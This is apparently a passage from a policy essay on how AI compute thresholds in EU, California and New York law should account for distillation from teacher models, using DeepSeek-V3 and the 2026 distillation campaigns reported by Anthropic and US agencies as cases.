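The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and commentators widely quoted its training cost as about $5.6 million. Casper and colleagues use it as their main example of narrow accounting.

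DeepSeek explains its $5.576 million figure in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training, the long first stage, when the model learns from general text, took 2.664 million of those hours. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000. Post-training, which teaches the model to answer questions well, took only 5,000 hours, or $10,000. DeepSeek states that the figure covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and trial experiments.

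The figure is the rental value of one training run, and DeepSeek never presented it as the budget of a whole project. Such figures generally leave a lot out. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a different model, notes that post-training and repeated evaluations make up a significant share of the work not counted in pre-training hours.

Casper and colleagues object that DeepSeek made V3 partly by distilling a stronger model of its own, R1, and that the figure leaves out R1's training. An internal version of R1 did generate solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and logic, which DeepSeek used to train specialized models that produced the final training examples. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, generated answers for tasks such as creative writing. When DeepSeek added the R1 data to V2.5 to measure its effect, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 74.6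 to 83.2.

Casper and colleagues are also right that the reported cost of V3 excludes R1. DeepSeek later put R1's training cost at $294,000, as CTV News reported in *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. That is almost 30 times the amount listed for V3's post-training, but adding it raises the total by only about 5%, to $5.87 million. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's own pre-trained base, as Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* records, so the V3 figure already includes most of the compute behind the teacher. The internal version of R1 that taught V3 may have cost more or less than the published one, and the specialized models and V2.5 would also add to the total. Still, R1's reported cost doesn't support Casper and colleagues' claim that the omission made the project look far cheaper than it was.

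Counting R1's compute would not have changed V3's legal class either. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A similar calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives 2.9 × 10^24. Adding 5% to either figure would still leave it far below 10^25.

The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI have made a different complaint about the same number. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory from September 2026, they call the number misleading because it leaves out the "true cost" of data that DeepSeek took from American models. Their complaint is about other companies' teachers, not about R1.

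The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train V3 and R1, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Most of the twelve came out after December 2024, so they can't have contributed to the version of V3 that the $5.6 million paid for. The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek told the referees of a paper in *Nature* that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). According to Stanford CRFM, DeepSeek has also acknowledged that some web pages in V3's pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

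The NSA, CISA and FBI don't offer a corrected figure, and it isn't obvious what one would include. They accuse six Chinese companies of together extracting "billions of tokens". If DeepSeek alone had taken 10 billion, they would have cost $100,000 at a market price of $10 per million, less than 2% of the quoted cost. The complaint is strong only if the true cost of an answer includes part of what the American companies spent training their models, a question Casper and colleagues leave open.

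The advisory also suggests that API spending may be hard to audit. The agencies describe companies that bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and sent requests through gray-market resellers. A flat subscription fee is a poor measure of how many tokens a company extracted, and a reseller's invoice may not identify the teacher. A cost threshold therefore works best for developers who buy answers openly.

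### Inheriting a status in New York

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, took the teacher into account without counting its FLOP. The version that passed in 2025 defined a frontier model in two ways. A model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. A model also qualified if its developer made it by applying "knowledge distillation" to a model that met those thresholds, as long as the student's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

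Under such a rule, the student inherits the teacher's legal status, so all its developer needs to know about the teacher is whether it was a frontier model. Nobody has to decide what share of the teacher's training compute to attribute to the student, and double counting is no longer a problem.

The clause applied to text as well as token probabilities, because the definition of knowledge distillation included training on a larger model's output. It also didn't require the teacher and the student to have the same owner. Unlike Casper and colleagues, however, New York counted only the cost of the student's final training run, priced at average US cloud rates, so money spent on a teacher's answers did not count toward the act's $5 million.

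Other parts of the text made the clause much narrower than it looks. The student had to be smaller than the teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities", which a developer can't establish before training. The method had to be supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce the answers it is given, so a teacher that only graded the student's attempts would probably not have counted. Most importantly, the act's duties fell only on large developers, meaning those that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on training such models. A start-up that spent $6 million on training a student with a competitor's answers could have had a frontier model but no duties, and would have needed to train 17 such models to pass $100 million.

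DeepSeek-V3 illustrates these conditions. Its training cost was just above the $5 million floor, at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed. R1, as a teacher, could not have given V3 frontier status, since it is no larger than V3 and took far less than 10^26 operations to train. A teacher such as GPT-4o might have, but OpenAI has not published its size or training compute, so neither DeepSeek nor New York could have been sure whether it qualified. Even if V3 had counted as a frontier model, DeepSeek would have had no duties unless it had spent more than $100 million on such models.

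Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. That version dropped both the distillation clause and the $100 million cost condition, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The replacement bill published by the New York State Senate confirms this, since its new definition depends on compute alone. Cooley describes most of the changes as aligning New York's law with California's.

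Companies that only use other developers' models, including through an API, will not count as frontier developers when the amended act takes effect in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company that trains a student on a teacher's API answers does more than use the teacher, but the act won't cover it either unless its own model passes 10^26 operations.

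### What California counts

California's SB 53, the source of New York's new definition, counts the compute for a model's original training run and for later changes such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Training a new student on a teacher's text doesn't modify the teacher, so the natural reading excludes the teacher's compute.

Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, argues that California may have to count the teacher's compute, because otherwise a developer could train a large teacher, distill it into a smaller model with similar abilities, and keep the smaller model outside the law. This gap is narrower for a company that owns its teacher. Under the statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), training the teacher is enough to make the company a frontier developer. If its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million,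 it must publish a safety framework for the teacher and report on the risks of using it internally. The company still avoids the transparency report that it would have to publish before releasing the student if the student were a frontier model. When the teacher belongs to another organization, the student's developer has trained no frontier model and has none of these duties.

Curl expects the California Department of Technology to settle the matter by updating the definition, but the statute only allows the department to recommend changes to the legislature. The department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, and its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.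 A rule that adds the teacher's FLOP does badly on all three criteria when the provider keeps the number secret. A rule based on status is simpler, but developers can apply it in advance only if they know the teacher's status.

### Small developers and undisclosed teachers

Both approaches could burden developers the laws were not meant to cover. Itemized estimates take work, and inheriting frontier status could give a small company the same duties as the laboratory whose model it used as a teacher. Spending or revenue minimums prevent this, but they also exempt most student models. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, the 3.8-billion-parameter student in the earlier examples would cost about $130,000 to train, far below New York's $5 million minimum.

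A revenue test can also cover the wrong companies. Curl's example is Airbnb, which has large revenues and uses Alibaba's open Qwen models. If Airbnb fine-tuned one for customer service and the law counted the compute used to train Qwen, Airbnb might qualify as a frontier developer. So might a large retailer that trained a small chatbot on a frontier model's answers, if the law counted the teacher's compute. Curl would limit the duties to companies with a substantial business in developing AI. This would exclude the retailer but still cover a specialized AI company that had distilled a competitor's model, unless a revenue test exempted it.

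A status rule would also need a minimum amount of teaching. DeepSeek found OpenAI's answers on ordinary web pages, and almost any developer that trains on recent web text will pick up some too. If any amount counted, nearly every new model might inherit frontier status. New York's requirement of similar capabilities would have excluded many of these models, but only after someone had tested them.

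The hardest problem for a status rule is that the teacher's status may be secret. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to a December 4, 2026 statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reported by IT之家. A customer might therefore reasonably assume that the leading Claude models are frontier models in the legal sense, and could easily be wrong. Students of the models below the threshold would not inherit frontier status, even where the teacher had advanced the frontier, because every error in the threshold carries over to a status rule based on it.

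New York's amended act will produce a public list of large frontier developers, but not of their models. Both states require transparency reports covering a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. Neither state requires a provider to state whether each model is above the threshold, though this could settle the question for all its customers and would reveal much less than a FLOP figure.

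## The case for moving the duty away from the student's developer

Every counting rule discussed so far relies on the student's developer to report, but other organizations hold most of the figures the developer lacks. The table shows what each party knows from its own records. "Cloud host" here means a company that runs an open teacher (one whose parameters anyone can download) and sells its answers.

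| Who | Student's own training compute | Teacher's tokens that entered training | Tokens the teacher generated | Teacher's FLOP per token | Teacher training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's developer | Yes | Yes | Only those it received | Only if the teacher is open | No |
| Teacher's provider | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dataset publisher | No | No | Yes, if it kept count | Only if the teacher is open | No |
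| Cloud host of an open teacher | Only if it also hosts the training | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regulator | From reports | If it asks | If it asks | If it asks | If it asks |

The main argument for giving the teacher's provider a duty is that it can fill in three columns from its own records, more than anyone else can. But it can't tell how many of its tokens entered a student's training. If the duty moved entirely to the provider, a regulator would learn how much compute went into a set of answers but not which model they trained. The more plausible options therefore split the duty, with the student's developer reporting what it used and somebody else supplying the rest.

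### What the other parties could report

A provider could state how many FLOP its model uses per token, and the student's developer would multiply this rate by its token count to get the generation compute. The provider could give every customer the same figure, so it wouldn't have to find out which customers were training models. It wouldn't need new measurements either, because Annex XI of the AI Act already requires most providers of general-purpose models to document the number of parameters and training compute. The AI Office can ask for this documentation.

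Publishing the rate is harder, because the FLOP per token is about twice the number of active parameters. A provider that published a rate of 10^12 would reveal that its model uses about 500 billion parameters for each token. It could instead file the rate confidentially with the regulator. The student's developer would file the teacher's name and the token count, and the regulator would multiply the rate by the count, so neither company would see the other's figure. Or the provider could publish only a ceiling, such as 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. A developer that had bought 10 billion tokens would then know that generating them took at most 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

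This is a logical option, but it doesn't appear to have a named advocate. It also covers only generation compute. A rule that counted the teacher's training compute would need that figure from the provider too, and providers guard it just as closely.

Alternatively, a provider could report customers that buy unusually large amounts of text. It sees the purchases as they happen, perhaps before the student model exists, and a regulator may have power over the provider even when the student's developer is abroad. Similar measures have supporters, although they want to stop unauthorized distillation, not count compute. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, favors letting AI companies share information about fraudulent accounts with each other and the US government, with protection from antitrust law. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing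 activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers.

Publishers of synthetic datasets could record which model wrote each answer and how many tokens they kept and discarded. This takes almost no extra work if the program that collects the answers also writes the record, whereas nobody can reliably reconstruct the discarded tokens years later. Every developer that downloads a dataset could use the same record. This too is only a logical option for accounting for compute. It would change little in the EU, where the guidelines exempt publicly accessible data, and publishers that used a closed teacher would still need the provider's rate.

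A regulator could also publish default values for developers that can't get real ones, as the EU does for its carbon border charge. When a foreign steel producer supplies no reliable emissions data, the importer can use a default that includes a markup, which gives the producer a reason to measure. Default values for training compute also lack an obvious advocate, but they would need no cooperation from the provider. All students of the same teacher would use the same rate, which would satisfy Erben and colleagues' concern for equal treatment.

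The developer in the earlier example used 8 × 10^24 FLOP for its own training and bought one trillion tokens. With a default of 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP per token, its total would be 1.05 × 10^25, above the threshold. If the teacher has 500 billion active parameters, the correct total is 9 × 10^24, below it. The developer would therefore want the provider to supply the real rate. Unlike a steel producer, which wants to keep its customer, an AI provider may have little interest in helping a competitor avoid regulation.

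Default values work less well for the teacher's training compute. If the rule counted all of that compute, a default above 10^25 would put every student of that teacher over the threshold, whatever the student's developer had done.

### The scale of the 2026 campaigns

Anthropic's disclosures this year are probably the best public evidence of what a provider can report about its customers. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude (prompts with their answers) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes campaigns by seven laboratories and gives counts for five of them.

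| Laboratory | Exchanges in the February account | Exchanges in the September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None reported | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None reported | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
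| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | None reported | No count |

The September figures add up to about 190 million, but they cover very different periods. DeepSeek's count is about a twelfth of Alibaba's, yet DeepSeek generated more than half as many exchanges per day.

In June, Anthropic also reported 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, which it attributed to Alibaba. That period overlaps with the September one, so the two counts can't simply be added. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October study by the US technology-policy organization SCSP, gives a total of at least 44.8 million, based on the February and June disclosures alone. SCSP warns that these are one provider's allegations and that the counts are minimums for different periods.

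By October, early evidence suggested that new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same reduction as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, the text that a model writes while working toward an answer. So Anthropic can track not only exchanges but also tokens, which a compute report would require. But such a report would need an amount, which a percentage reduction doesn't provide.

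### What a provider can't see

The case for provider-side reporting looks strongest with MiniMax. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. A report to a regulator then would have arrived earlier than any report based on the finished student model.

A duty to report large customers would have missed most of the activity unless the provider had already worked out who was behind the accounts. In February the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. Anthropic connected them to laboratories by investigating them, and it describes prompts that looked harmless individually. A simple volume threshold would mostly have flagged large, ordinary businesses.

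Even when a provider knows who the customer is, it can't tell how much text the customer used for training. Anthropic names Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 as students of Claude but doesn't say how many exchanges entered their training. Alibaba also used Claude to develop internal infrastructure and research model architecture. Zhipu generated over 3 million exchanges in ten days in June, mostly to clean text it had already collected. Counting all of these exchanges as new training data would overstate what the student received.

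In another Zhipu campaign, the main teacher belonged to a different American company, and Claude mostly graded that model's answers. Each company's records would show only its own model's part. Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's replies. It saved at least some of these exchanges, but Anthropic doesn't report how many.

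SenseTime is an even harder case, because some of the exchanges it used came from data vendors. The people who wrote the prompts were users of other services and had no connection with SenseTime, so the company might not have appeared on a list of Claude's largest customers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, also describes purchases of third-party conversations as harder to stop than direct attacks. Anthropic may know about SenseTime's purchases partly because SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs, which a provider can't count on a competitor doing.

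A record filed by the dataset's maker would help, but the vendors have good reasons not to file one. They sell privately, and some collected the conversations without the users' knowledge. Researchers who openly release a dataset and want others to use it are more likely to file a record.

Of the options for closed teachers, the confidential rate works best in these cases. The provider doesn't have to identify students or guess what customers did with the answers, but the method still depends on the student's developer to report the teacher and the number of tokens honestly. Default values have the same weakness, because they can replace an unknown rate but can't reveal an undisclosed purchase.

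Counting distillation also conflicts with preventing it. A provider that discovers an unauthorized distillation campaign will normally close the accounts, so its records mainly cover what it failed to stop. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise providers that suspect distillation to alter their answers subtly to make them less useful for training. An altered answer takes about as much compute to generate as a good one, so if many providers followed this advice, a count of tokens would attribute to the student compute that did little to improve it.

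Good answers from a strong teacher don't always help either. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, calls quantity a crude measure of impact and notes that a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse. Sokhansanj made a similar point in July, noting that DeepSeek's models were among China's most powerful even though it had 150,000 exchanges to MiniMax's 13 million. The September count weakens his description of DeepSeek's distillation as limited, but it doesn't affect his point about the models DeepSeek had released before then.

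### The official advisory and the replies

In a joint advisory on September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI officially backed allegations that had come mainly from companies. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of running distillation campaigns. They think the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, and they describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. In more cautious testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026) found strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models, but described distillation as far from the only factor.

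The agencies go further than Anthropic in matching teachers with students, which an attribution rule requires. But most of the twelve teachers they list for DeepSeek are too recent to have taught the original V3, and at least eight are too recent to have taught the original R1, released on January 20, 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available by then, and perhaps a third teacher, since "GPT-4 Mini" may mean GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, the Gemini 2.5 previews in the spring, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September.

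Later versions of DeepSeek's models can't fully explain the list, because the agencies date the extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 was on the market. Either the dates or the list must be wrong for those three. The wider accusation could still be true, but nobody could use the list to calculate the compute behind a particular DeepSeek model.

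A smaller mismatch concerns Moonshot. The agencies identify Claude Fable 5 as a significant source of training data for Kimi K3, while Anthropic describes ten days of Moonshot traffic that went overwhelmingly to its Opus models. The two accounts may refer to different months, but the difference matters for a compute report because Opus and Fable could have different rates per token and training compute.

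The Chinese government rejected the advisory without discussing these details. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions. The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and a typical double standard, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CRI's *중국 상무부, 미국의 AI '증류' 의혹 제기는 "근거 없는 전형적 이중잣대"* (2026). By September 18, China was also warning of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale.

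Stan (2026) points out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry didn't address any of the allegations against individual companies, and that no company was publicly known to have rebutted them by September 10. An American source gives some support to the commerce ministry's charge of a double standard. Sokhansanj recalls Elon Musk testifying in court this year that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally distill one another's models.

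### Why an honest report is risky

If AI companies generally distill one another's models, a duty to report it would affect many of them. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers, and OpenAI's terms contain a similar ban. A developer that reported training on 10 billion tokens from a competitor's API would give that competitor evidence of a breach of contract. Anthropic also doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, so a Chinese company that named Claude as its teacher could be admitting to two breaches.

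These terms apply only to unauthorized training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes authorized from adversarial distillation. A developer with the provider's permission can report its teacher without fear. A reporting duty would therefore produce good data only on authorized students.

Sokhansanj explains why the legal risk may be smaller than the word "theft" implies. Copyright protects AI-written text only when a human contributed enough to it. A trade-secret claim is difficult because any customer can see the model's answers. Breaking a provider's terms generally doesn't by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. But a company that used false identities to get around a block might violate that act, and a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April would add sanctions. A truthful compute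 report from such a company could be evidence in a criminal case.

The EU already creates this problem through its template for public training-data summaries, in which it asks providers to name the models that generated their synthetic data. A confidential compute filing would be safer. The regulator could promise to use the filing only for classification, and under the system of confidential rates it wouldn't have to tell the teacher's provider which students had named its model. But a promise by the European Commission would not bind an American prosecutor, so a cautious lawyer might still advise a developer to omit the teacher.

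Providers keep model size secret because it would help competitors work out their costs. They also have an interest in how large the distillation campaigns they report appear. In February, Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for US export controls on advanced chips, a policy it has consistently supported. That is no reason to think its counts are false, but a regulator relying on providers' reports would need a way to check them.

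A duty to report customers would also create privacy problems. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi had fed their own users' conversations into Claude, including names, company data and other sensitive information. Those users had never dealt with Anthropic, yet a provider that sent a regulator samples of suspicious exchanges as proof would be sending their data too. A report limited to account names and token counts would avoid most of this but would be harder to verify.

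Open teacher models raise fewer of these difficulties. Anyone can read the number of active parameters from the published model, and a cloud host can count the tokens it sells. Erben and colleagues mention that compute providers could verify a developer's usage. A host that only rents out chips would know less than one that sells tokens, because it would see the machine hours but not necessarily which model was running.

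### Designation by capability

Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk without requiring anyone to attribute compute. The model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of models with "high-impact capabilities", the Act's term for abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and its number of users, as well as parameters, data and compute. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

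Designating student models by capability is attractive because the Commission doesn't need to consider their teachers. It can test a model that learned from a competitor's API in the same way as one that learned from public web pages. SCSP notes that benchmark data can't separate a Chinese company's own progress from its gains through distillation. The Commission would have to deal with that problem under a compute rule that counts the teacher.

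Capability testing has institutional support. Other studies from Erben and colleagues' expert pool include a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities, an assessment of safety benchmarks and a study of reach as a criterion. But Erben and colleagues prefer compute as the initial filter. They argue that other measures meet regulators' needs less well overall, and timing is one of their main reasons.

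Nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists. Erben and colleagues propose that, under a compute threshold, providers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training. If models are designated by capability instead, duties such as protecting the model against theft may begin only after training, testing and a formal decision. If the developer has published the model's weights by then, anyone may have a copy, and the Commission can't get them back. This is a serious drawback for student models in particular, because many distilled models are open.

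Equivalence is also hard to define. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines over 50 benchmarks into one score, SCSP puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158. The Commission would have to decide whether a five-point gap still counts as equivalent. A student is often somewhat less capable than its teacher, so a strict standard could exempt even very capable students. Under a loose standard, the Commission would have to designate many more models and support each decision with evidence that could survive a court challenge.

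To compare capabilities, a regulator also has to choose tests, get access to the model and keep the tests current, none of which a compute threshold requires. Developers can train for tests they know about. A compute threshold can still help the Commission decide which models to examine first, but it will miss some student models if the count leaves out the teacher's training compute.

### Regulating the developer

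Another approach is to stop classifying models individually. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or their uses. Erben and colleagues don't propose this, but they acknowledge that some difficulties with compute thresholds illustrate the challenges of a "model-focused" approach.

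A law of this kind could identify companies by their total spending on AI research, for example, and give them duties that apply to all their work. Alibaba would have the same duties whether Qwen learned from Claude, from another Qwen model or from neither. The duties could begin before a training run, which avoids the delay in designation by capability. They could also cover how a company uses its models internally and how well it protects them, even if it never releases them.

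California's law partly follows this approach. Its heaviest duties depend partly on a company's revenue, but they apply only if the company has also trained a model above the compute threshold. To remove the attribution problem, a law would have to rely on the company's characteristics alone.

The spending limit would then miss small companies, a considerable drawback because distillation lets a company acquire strong capabilities cheaply. Lowering the limit would catch more of them, but also many companies that pose little risk. Revenue is no better a guide, as Curl's example of Airbnb showed.

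The law would also need to define which legal entities count as one company. According to Anthropic's September account, MiniMax collected exchanges through a shell company that had no obvious link to it. If a regulator looked at each entity separately, a developer could divide its spending among several and stay below the limit. Counting a corporate group as one developer would fix this in principle, but the regulator would still have to discover that the companies belonged to the same group.

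Finally, a regulator can't tell from a developer's size which of the developer's models need attention. Alibaba has released many versions of Qwen, most of them small. Applying the heaviest duties to all of them would be wasteful, so the regulator or the company would have to choose which ones warrant those duties, by testing the models or estimating the compute behind them.

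## Whether an outsider can estimate the compute behind API answers

When a closed provider reveals nothing about its model, Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate of the compute behind its answers. Erben and colleagues would leave that compute out, partly because the figures are missing. How much this disagreement matters depends on the amount of compute involved.

Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 63% of the EU's 10^25 threshold. The student also learned from a closed model's answers, and an outsider (the student's developer or a regulator) wants to know how much compute to add for generating those answers.

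### An estimate from tokens

generation compute ≈ exchanges × tokens per exchange × 2 × teacher's active parameters

Public evidence exists only for the number of exchanges, and it comes from Anthropic's accounts of this year's distillation campaigns. The table uses Anthropic's February and September counts.

| Input or result | February count | September count | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 16 million | 190 million | Anthropic's reports |
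| Tokens per exchange | 5,000 | 10,000 | Assumed |
| Tokens in total | 80 billion | 1.9 trillion | Calculated |
| Teacher's active parameters | 50 billion to 1 trillion | 50 billion to 1 trillion | Assumed |
| Generation compute (FLOP) | 8 × 10^21 to 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^23 to 3.8 × 10^24 | Calculated |
| Compared with the student's own compute | 0.1% to 2.5% | 3% to 60% | Calculated |
| Student's total (FLOP) | 6.3 × 10^24 to 6.5 × 10^24 | 6.5 × 10^24 to 1.01 × 10^25 | Calculated |

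With the February count, generation compute hardly changes the total. With the September count, the top of the range just passes the threshold.

Both counts combine several laboratories, so neither describes a single student. Anthropic attributed most of the February exchanges to MiniMax. The largest single-laboratory count in Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), is Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. On the same assumptions, those exchanges took at most 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and the student's total would be 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the threshold.

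The counts could also be too low. In June, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported Anthropic's earlier figure for Alibaba. That figure covered 45 days and averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. The September figure averaged about 1.6 million a day over three months, with a peak of nearly 3 million. Either Alibaba sped up or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed. Anthropic can also count only exchanges with Claude, and a student model may have had other teachers.

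The assumed length of an exchange matters just as much. In February, Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. A teacher with a trillion active parameters would use 8 × 10^23 FLOP to generate 400 billion tokens, or 13% of the student's own compute instead of 2.5%. At 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's exchanges would total 3.8 trillion tokens, and a teacher with about 490 billion active parameters would be enough to bring the student's total past 10^25 FLOP.

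### An estimate from spending

A customer that doesn't know the teacher's size normally knows what it paid. Casper and colleagues mention the market value of compute as a basis for estimates, and the calculation might go like this:

generation compute ≈ spending × (1 − provider's margin) ÷ price per chip-hour × peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilization

The margin is the share of the price that doesn't pay for computing. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the provider achieves. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the 80 billion tokens in the February example cost $800,000. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per hour.

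| Input or result | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's margin | 80% | 50% | 20% | Assumed |
| Computing cost | $160,000 | $400,000 | $640,000 | Calculated |
| Price per chip-hour | $4 | $2 | $1 | Assumed |
| Chip-hours | 40,000 | 200,000 | 640,000 | Calculated |
| Utilization | 5% | 20% | 40% | Assumed |
| Generation compute (FLOP) | 7.2 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 9.2 × 10^23 | Calculated |

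The high estimate is 128 times the low one. This range exaggerates the likely error because it sets every input to its extreme at once. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the uncertainty at a factor of two or more when analysts infer a model's size from its price, speed and the cost of hardware.

Utilization is probably the hardest input to guess. A model generates an answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's parameters from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Providers therefore process many customers' requests together, so one read serves them all. An outsider can't see how many requests share a chip.

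Each method provides a check on the other. If 80 billion tokens took 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP, the teacher had 5.8 trillion active parameters, far above the range assumed earlier, so at least one of the inputs to the high estimate is probably wrong. The middle estimate implies about 900 billion, near the top of the range.

The spending method fails for flat-rate subscriptions. A customer who extracted 500 million tokens through a $200 monthly subscription would have paid $5,000 at the assumed API price, so an estimate based on the subscription fee would be 25 times too low. Interconnects notes that Anthropic's February post doesn't specify whether the laboratories used the API, the chat app or the coding tool Claude Code.

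Some distillers pay nothing. Anthropic describes proxy services that open accounts with stolen credit cards and use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, so the victims are billed. MiniMax may have made money from its exchanges, since Anthropic believes it set up a service selling access to American models so that it could collect its customers' conversations.

### Tokens missing from the file

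The token method may greatly underestimate the compute behind API answers. A developer can count the tokens in its own files, but the teacher may have processed many more tokens than the developer received.

Providers often hide the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic says that Claude returns a summary instead of its full reasoning, partly to make the transcripts less useful for training. Suppose the teacher writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, and the customer receives the answer with a 500-token summary. The transcript contains 1,000 tokens, but the teacher generated at least 9,500. A direct customer can often correct for this, because providers commonly charge for the full reasoning and list it on the bill. A developer that bought the transcripts from a reseller has only the text.

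Hidden reasoning also makes it harder to interpret the 90 to 99% fall in harvested data that Anthropic reported in October. According to Reuters, the new safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning. Claude may still generate reasoning that the distiller no longer receives, in which case the compute used for generation has fallen by less than the amount of data harvested. If both had fallen by 90%, a campaign like Alibaba's would now add at most 3 × 10^23 FLOP to the example student, about 5% of the student's own compute.

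The teacher uses compute to process the prompt as well as to generate the answer. Processing the prompt matters most for agents, which are models that complete a task in many steps and receive the whole history again at each step. If a task has 40 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the history grows from 2,000 to 80,000 tokens. A provider that processes the whole history at every step handles 1.64 million tokens in total. A provider that caches the results of earlier steps handles only the 80,000 new tokens, about a twentieth as many. The transcript is the same in both cases, so an outsider can't tell from the text which figure is right, though an itemized bill may show it.

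Several of the campaigns targeted this kind of work. Alibaba's exchanges, for example, included software engineering and other long tasks. The assumed 10,000 tokens per exchange could therefore be far too low if there was no caching, or too high if there was.

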